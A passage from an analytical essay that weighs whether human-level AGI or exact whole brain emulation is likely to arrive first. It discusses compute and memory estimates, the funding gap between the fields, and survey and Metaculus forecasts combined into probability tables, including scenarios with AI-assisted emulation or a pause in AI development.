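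The third premise matters more if current methods stop improving. Byrnes wrote in 2023 that he did not expect language models to scale up to AGI. If he is right, AGI is more likely to come from brain research. The premise would also matter if governments banned ordinary AGI research. One commenter on *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* suggests funding emulation during such a ban, and the post's author replies that emulation research is itself AGI research. If so, the ban would also have to cover much of the work on emulation, or somebody might build neuromorphic AGI before the first emulation was ready.

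The premise also affects which research people should support. Eth thinks emulation would be the safest kind of AGI to get first, and he wants to speed up neural probes, which would help neuromorphic AGI but help emulation more. He expects neuromorphic AGI to arrive close in time to emulation and probably further from de novo AGI. So even if the third premise is true by default, a small push from funders could be enough to put emulation ahead of neuromorphic AGI, though not ahead of de novo AGI.

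### How much computing power each goal needs

In a 2020 report on the brain's computing power, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith distinguished the computation needed to match what the brain can do from the computation needed to model how the brain does it. Matching its abilities may take much less computation. Byrnes gives an extreme example in a comment on *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*. Any modern computer can run a version of *Pong*, a simple tennis game from 1972, but he says even the fastest could not run it in real time by simulating every transistor in a chip.

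*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* starts from an estimate of 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second for a fairly detailed emulation. It reduces this to between 3 × 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁸, mainly by skipping inactive synapses and using less precise arithmetic. Memory then becomes the main problem, because the emulation has to keep 3 to 5 petabytes of data about its synapses. An H100, one of Nvidia's AI chips, holds 80 gigabytes:

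3,000,000 gigabytes ÷ 80 gigabytes ≈ 37,500 chips

The analysis's central estimate is 20,000 chips, which seems to require compressing the data. That is far more than a language model needs to answer a question.

This comparison leaves out training. Developers have to train an AI before it can do anything useful, whereas a good copy of Helen would start with everything she had learned. Training the largest language models takes tens of thousands of chips for weeks or months, so an emulation might need no more chips than AI developers already use.

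Whether computing power affects the order therefore depends on how much detail an emulation needs. The analysis expects the world to have the equivalent of 40 million H100s by the end of 2026, and says that each can do 67 trillion operations per second of the kind a brain simulation uses:

40 million × 67 trillion ≈ 2.7 × 10²¹ operations per second

The 37,500 chips would be about 0.1% of the total, so computing power would not delay emulation much. But Sandberg and Bostrom's figure for a level 5 emulation, 10²² operations per second, is nearly four times what all the chips in that total could do together. Their level 6 figure, 10²⁵, is nearly 4,000 times as much. The fourth premise is therefore weak if the simpler model is good enough, and strong if an emulation has to track the brain's chemistry. Running Helen slowly would reduce the computing power needed, but testing whether she learned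 normally over a year of her time would then take much longer than a real year.

### Money and talent

The 2026 analysis puts spending on AI in the hundreds of billions of dollars and annual funding for emulation in the low tens of millions, a ratio of roughly ten thousand to one. Only a few hundred people work directly on emulation, a tiny number compared with the AI industry's workforce.

The gap is likely to last because an unfinished AI, unlike an unfinished upload, can earn money. An accounting firm will pay for software that does a tenth of its work, and the developer can spend the income on a better version. An upload that captured only a tenth of Helen would be of no use to her family, so they wouldn't pay for it.

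Funding for emulation could still grow, as it did for AGI. Goertzel complained in 2007 that nobody was funding AGI seriously, and within twenty years it had become one of the largest investments in the world. Hanson expects large profits from uploads that can do jobs, which could attract investors in the same way. But those profits would come only after emulation succeeded, and researchers need the money now. According to the 2026 analysis, a billion dollars is 10 to 50 times the world's current annual spending on emulation, yet scanning one human brain could use up all of it. Still, according to the same analysis, funding on the scale of AI's could make emulation arrive considerably sooner.

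The funding gap is therefore a strong reason to expect AGI first if AGI arrives in the next decade or two, while the gap is still this large. It is a weaker reason if AGI takes a century, because nobody can know what people will be funding by then. Byrnes is pessimistic about emulation coming before other forms of AGI, but he does not call it hopeless.

### An order without a date

If the five premises are true, human-level AGI will probably come before exact emulation, but the premises don't imply a date for either. They are consistent with AGI in 2030 and an exact emulation in 2032, or with AGI in 2150 and an emulation in 2400. So even if Goertzel is wrong about 2020, he could still be right that AGI will come first.

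The length of the gap between AGI and exact brain emulation is just as uncertain. An AGI might help researchers finish an emulation within a year or two, but it might also find that the necessary information does not survive in dead tissue.

The premises don't show that exact emulation is possible either. If the brain has no level below which the details stop mattering, AGI could arrive without exact emulation ever following. The premises also assume that AGI is possible, so they give no reason to reject Landgrebe and Smith's argument that it isn't.

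The conclusion also depends on what counts as AGI. The premises are most convincing if AGI means a system with the abilities of one capable adult. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition is so much stricter that an exact emulation of one piano teacher could conceivably come before an AGI that met it.

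## What forecasts say about the order

Most people who have put dates on these goals expect AGI decades before anyone emulates a human brain. The dates are hard to compare because the forecasters answered different questions, and some gave a date assuming that the event will happen.

### Dates for a human brain emulation

One commonly quoted year is 2064. It comes from Sandberg's *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (2014), a computer model that generated 100,000 imaginary futures. Each future picks at random how much detail an emulation needs (usually around level 5 in the 2008 scheme), how much a project can spend on computing (between $1 million and $1 billion) and how fast computers improve. It also picks a year within three decades when serious work on scanning whole brains begins, and how long the scanning and the neuroscience then take. Emulation arrives when the slowest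 part is ready:

arrival = the latest of (hardware, scanning, neuroscience)

Of the model's futures in which emulation arrives, a quarter have it before 2053, half before 2064 and three quarters before 2080. Only 2.4% have it before 2040. These dates leave out the 20% of all futures in which computers never become powerful enough. The model also assumes that neuroscientists can work out how to turn a scan into a working emulation.

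Earlier versions of the paper gave 2059, and the date moved when Sandberg switched to newer data on the price of computing. Hanson complained in *Computing Cost Floor Soon* that the model makes the cost of computing fall to a floor by about 2040. When Sandberg tried a curve with no floor, the median moved later, to 2115, even though computing could keep getting cheaper, because that curve followed the slow long-term improvement in computers and not the faster improvement after 2000. He writes that other data and curves do not change his conclusions drastically. That is fair for his main conclusion, that emulation could go from very unlikely to likely within a few decades, but not for the date, which moved by half a century because of one choice about computer prices. He also says that the inputs are largely his own guesses.

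In *What are memories made of?*, Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025) instead surveyed 312 neuroscientists, between August and October 2024, who had either published on how brains store memories or presented at a computational neuroscience conference. They defined an emulation as a digital brain whose behaviour is indistinguishable from that of the brain it was based on, which is close to exact emulation. Respondents gave the years by which they were 10%, 50% and 90% confident that someone would have emulated at least one member of each species. The table gives the median answers.

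| Species | 10% confident | 50% confident | 90% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

The dates for humans are less precise than they look, because respondents had to choose from a list that jumped from 2095 to 2125. Someone who thought 2110 had to move the date by 15 years. Fewer than one in ten of the people invited took part, but the invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory, so it probably didn't attract an unusual number of emulation enthusiasts.

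People who work on emulation tend to be more optimistic. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from human brain simulation* (2026) reports that scientists could re-create the brain function of a small animal within several years and that human emulation might happen "in our lifetime". Asimov Press likewise published an estimate of a few years for flies or fish larvae. But the neuroscientists' median estimate for the worm, which has far fewer neurons than either, is 2045. Part of the gap may come from different standards for success, since a model can reproduce much of what a fly's brain does and still be distinguishable from the fly.

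By October 2025, 173 people had answered the Metaculus question *When will the human brain first be successfully emulated in full?* (2019). Their combined estimate was November 2073, about fifty years earlier than the neuroscientists' median. Metaculus users also expect AGI soon, and some may assume that it will help emulate the brain.

### Dates for AGI

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel to forecast AGI, using the institute's own demanding definition. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median forecast for the year was 2050, and a separate group of forecasters with strong track records had a median of 2047.

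The panel's answers imply about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (half of 80%), and a 50% chance only some years later.

Metaculus users expected AGI much earlier. In July 2026 their median forecast was August 2028 for "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for the harder question, which adds robotics and a two-hour Turing test. The institute's question, unlike either of these, requires a system to outperform leading professionals in every desk job. Its panel also has to agree that AGI exists, which could take years after the machine is built.

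Forecasts depend heavily on how the event is defined, even when the same people answer. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Full automation also requires employers to adopt the machines, but a gap of 69 years is hard to explain by adoption alone. Changing only the wording of a question can move the answers by 10 to 15 years.

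The researchers' forecast of 2047 was also 13 years earlier than the median from a survey only a year before. Forecasts can shift that much in a year, so one from 2023 is a poor guide to what researchers think in late 2026. Wording doesn't explain all of the disagreement. According to the same review, people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions.

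| Who forecast | When | Event | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg's model | 2014 | A human brain emulation, if one ever arrives | 2064 |
| Neuroscientists asked by Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues | 2024 | An emulation that behaves indistinguishably from one human's brain | 2125 |
| Metaculus users | October 2025 | A human brain emulated "in full" | November 2073 |
| AI researchers | 2023 | Machines that outperform humans at every task | 2047 |
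| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | April–May 2026 | AGI by the institute's definition, if it arrives before 2100 | 2050 |
| Metaculus users | July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus users | July 2026 | The first general AI system | October 2032 |

Every AGI date in the table is earlier than every emulation date. The closest two are 2050 for AGI and 2064 for emulation, and both are conditional.

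### Dates for virtual humans

None of these forecasts is about virtual humans. GPT-4.5 has already met the weakest standard for one by passing for human in five-minute conversations. Metaculus' harder AGI question includes a stronger standard, a two-hour Turing test with images and audio. Anyone who expects a system to meet all of the question's requirements by 2032 must therefore expect one to pass this test by then. Passing it would still not show that Tom could manage a forty-year working life.

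If Tom must also have experiences, a survey of 67 specialists gives a rough upper limit on his chances. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) asked when someone would create a computer system capable of subjective experience, with a capacity for welfare at least roughly as high as a typical human's. The median answers were a 20% chance by 2030, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100. A conscious Tom would be one such system, so he can't be more likely than such systems in general. He may be much less likely, because the median participant expected only 10% of them to have a social role ten years after the first one appeared.

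### Forecasts of the order itself

In July 2026, 92 people on Metaculus put the chance that mind uploading would happen before AGI at 0.5%. In October 2025, 434 forecasters on a similar question, *Brain Emulation Produces First Human AI*, gave a 1% chance that a functioning, lasting and sane emulation of a human would arrive before any other human-level digital intelligence.

The second figure overstates the chance that AGI will come first. If neither technology has arrived by 2060, Metaculus will close the question as ambiguous and score no forecasts. Forecasters are therefore comparing the two only in futures where at least one arrives by then. Someone like Hanson, who thinks emulation will come first and AGI could take a century or more, could be right about the order without the question ever resolving in his favour.

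The specialists Caviola and Saad surveyed gave emulation a better chance, but they were forecasting the first conscious computer system, not the first AGI. Their median estimates were 50% for a system built by machine learning, 15% for a brain simulation, 10% for something else and 20% for there never being one. An AGI that felt nothing would not count, so nearly everyone who worries that language models can't be conscious has a reason to give brain simulation higher odds here without expecting it to arrive before AGI. Participants also thought brain simulations were the most likely kind of computer system to be capable of experience in principle, at 88% compared with 70% for machine learning. Even a simulated animal brain could count as the first conscious system if its capacity for welfare was high enough. Still, 89% of participants thought conscious systems were unlikely to arrive before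 AGI.

### Putting the dates together

The two expert surveys can also be combined to estimate the chance of each order. The Forecasting Research Institute's answers imply a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, 40% between 2051 and 2100, and 20% later or never. If the chance of emulation rises in a straight line from zero in 2025 to the neuroscientists' 10% in 2075, and then in a straight line to 50% in 2125, it has a 5% chance of arriving by 2050, 25% between 2051 and 2100, and 70% later or never. The emulation figures are illustrative, because nobody asked the neuroscientists about 2050 or 2100.

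If the two arrivals are independent, the chance of each combination is one probability multiplied by the other:

| | Emulation by 2050 (5%) | Emulation 2051–2100 (25%) | Emulation later or never (70%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AGI by 2050 (40%)** | 2% | 10% | 28% |
| **AGI 2051–2100 (40%)** | 2% | 10% | 28% |
| **AGI later or never (20%)** | 1% | 5% | 14% |

AGI falls in an earlier period in three of the cells:

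10% + 28% + 28% = 66%

Emulation falls in an earlier period in three others:

2% + 1% + 5% = 8%

In the remaining 26%, both fall in the same period, so the table doesn't show which comes first. More than half of that 26% is futures where neither arrives this century.

Replacing the neuroscientists' forecasts with Sandberg's model makes the result less one-sided. Counting the simulated futures in which emulation fails, his model gives emulation roughly a 15% chance of arriving by 2050, a 55% chance between 2051 and 2100, and a 30% chance of arriving later or never. There is then a 46% chance that AGI arrives in an earlier period than emulation, and a 20% chance of the reverse. These figures probably overstate emulation's chances, because the model is twelve years old and in most of its futures emulation was held up by slow computers, whereas researchers today lack data about how neurons behave.

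An earlier AGI forecast has the opposite effect. Someone who agrees with the Metaculus median of 2032 might give AGI an 80% chance of arriving by 2050, a 15% chance of arriving in the second half of the century and a 5% chance of arriving after that. Combined with the neuroscientists' dates for emulation, these figures give an 87% chance that AGI arrives in an earlier period than emulation and a 2% chance of the reverse.

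The institute's definition also puts AGI later than most other definitions would. If an AGI only has to match one capable adult, it will arrive sooner, and the 66% is too low. The emulation would have trouble meeting the institute's definition even if it came first. Forty-one Metaculus users estimated that an hour of the first human emulation's time would cost $7,620 to run. The institute allows an AGI to cost at most five times as much as human labour, so at that price Helen's copy would have to replace someone who earned over $1,500 an hour.

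### If AI speeds up emulation

The timing of AGI and mind uploading is linked, because AI already helps map brains. Zanichelli and colleagues credit AI tracing and faster electron microscopes for the steep fall in the cost of mapping a neuron. Google's AI system PATHFINDER is one of the three techniques behind Asimov Press's five-year estimate for a mouse brain map, though the other two come from chemistry and biology.

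A human map would be hopeless without this help. In the cubic millimetre of human cortex that researchers have mapped, experts spent more than three and a half hours correcting the software's mistakes in each neuron they checked. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* calculates what that would mean for a whole brain:

86 billion neurons × 3.5 hours ≈ 300 billion hours

At 2,000 working hours a year, that is 150 million years of work, though better software might eliminate almost all of it. The same analysis estimates that photographing a human brain would take one of today's electron microscopes about 190,000 years. Software can't shorten that, so someone would have to build more microscopes or better ones.

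AI's effect on the rest of the work is harder to predict. Researchers need to know how synapses change over hours and days, but the microscopes that show a synapse in enough detail destroy the tissue, so nobody can look at the same one twice. An AI could try to work out the rules of these changes by simulating synapses molecule by molecule. According to the analysis, each simulated measurement would cost 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as a laboratory one with current methods. An AGI might find much cheaper methods, but it would still have to check them against living cells.

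An early AGI might speed up emulation. In the table above, AGI arrives by 2050 and emulation arrives later in 38% of futures. If AGI brings emulation forward to before 2050 in half of those, the share of futures in which AGI arrives in an earlier period than emulation falls from 66% to 47%. The undecided share, in which both arrive in the same period, rises from 26% to 45%. AGI still comes first in the 19 percentage points that moved, because emulation arrived early only with AGI's help. The share in which emulation comes first stays at 8%.

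The 8% might be too high. If AGI is late because AI research in general has gone badly, the software for tracing neurons will probably be worse too, and emulation will also be late. The exception is if AI becomes good enough to solve most of emulation's problems but stalls just short of AGI. This could happen because tracing neurons doesn't require general intelligence, although tracing is only one of the problems.

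Forecasters disagree about how long emulation would take once AGI had arrived. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates six months at best, with a superintelligent AI and around $10 billion of equipment, and more realistically over a year. On the Metaculus question *Five years after AGI, will human mind uploading have happened?* (will_aldred, 2024), the 76 respondents as of November 2025 put the chance at 1%.

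On a related question, these forecasters gave a 65% chance that treatments for radical life extension would be widely available five years after AGI. They therefore seem to expect AGI to be useful in biology, but to regard uploading as unusually hard or to doubt that anyone would pay for it so soon. Their 1% estimate also covers AGIs that are no smarter than a capable adult, whereas the shorter estimates assume a superintelligence and someone willing to have it work on brains.

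Bringing the neuroscientists' dates for emulation forward to account for AGI may also count its effect twice. They were not told what to assume about AI, so those who expected AGI to help will have allowed for it already. Their median of 2125 suggests that most of them either expected AGI to be late or did not expect it to help much.

### If AI development paused for a long time

Pausing AGI would give emulation more time to arrive first. Suppose governments prevented AGI until 2050 without affecting emulation, and the 40% chance of AGI by then moved into the second half of the century. The chance of emulation arriving in an earlier period than AGI would rise only from 8% to 10%, because the neuroscientists gave emulation so little chance of arriving by 2050. If the pause lasted until 2100, emulation's chance of arriving in an earlier period would be 30%.

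The play-money market *Conditional on no AGI, will a human brain be uploaded before 2053?* stood at 38%, compared with about 6% by that year on the straight line through the neuroscientists' answers. Very few people had traded in the market, so its price is weak evidence. Its test is also easier to meet, since the emulation only has to appear to behave like a human brain, not like one particular person's. One commenter there, who had published on emulation, wrote that they had become much more pessimistic about it arriving before AGI.

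A pause probably would affect emulation, though, and the rules would determine whether it sped emulation up or slowed it down. If governments banned only the training of more capable general models, researchers could keep their tracing software and use existing models to improve it. Some of the money and talent now in AI might also move to emulation. If governments instead restricted advanced chips, mapping a brain and running the emulation would both become harder. Governments might also restrict emulation research to stop it from leading to neuromorphic AGI.

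If a pause didn't change the neuroscientists' dates, it would have to last until about 2125 for emulation to have an even chance of arriving before the pause ended.
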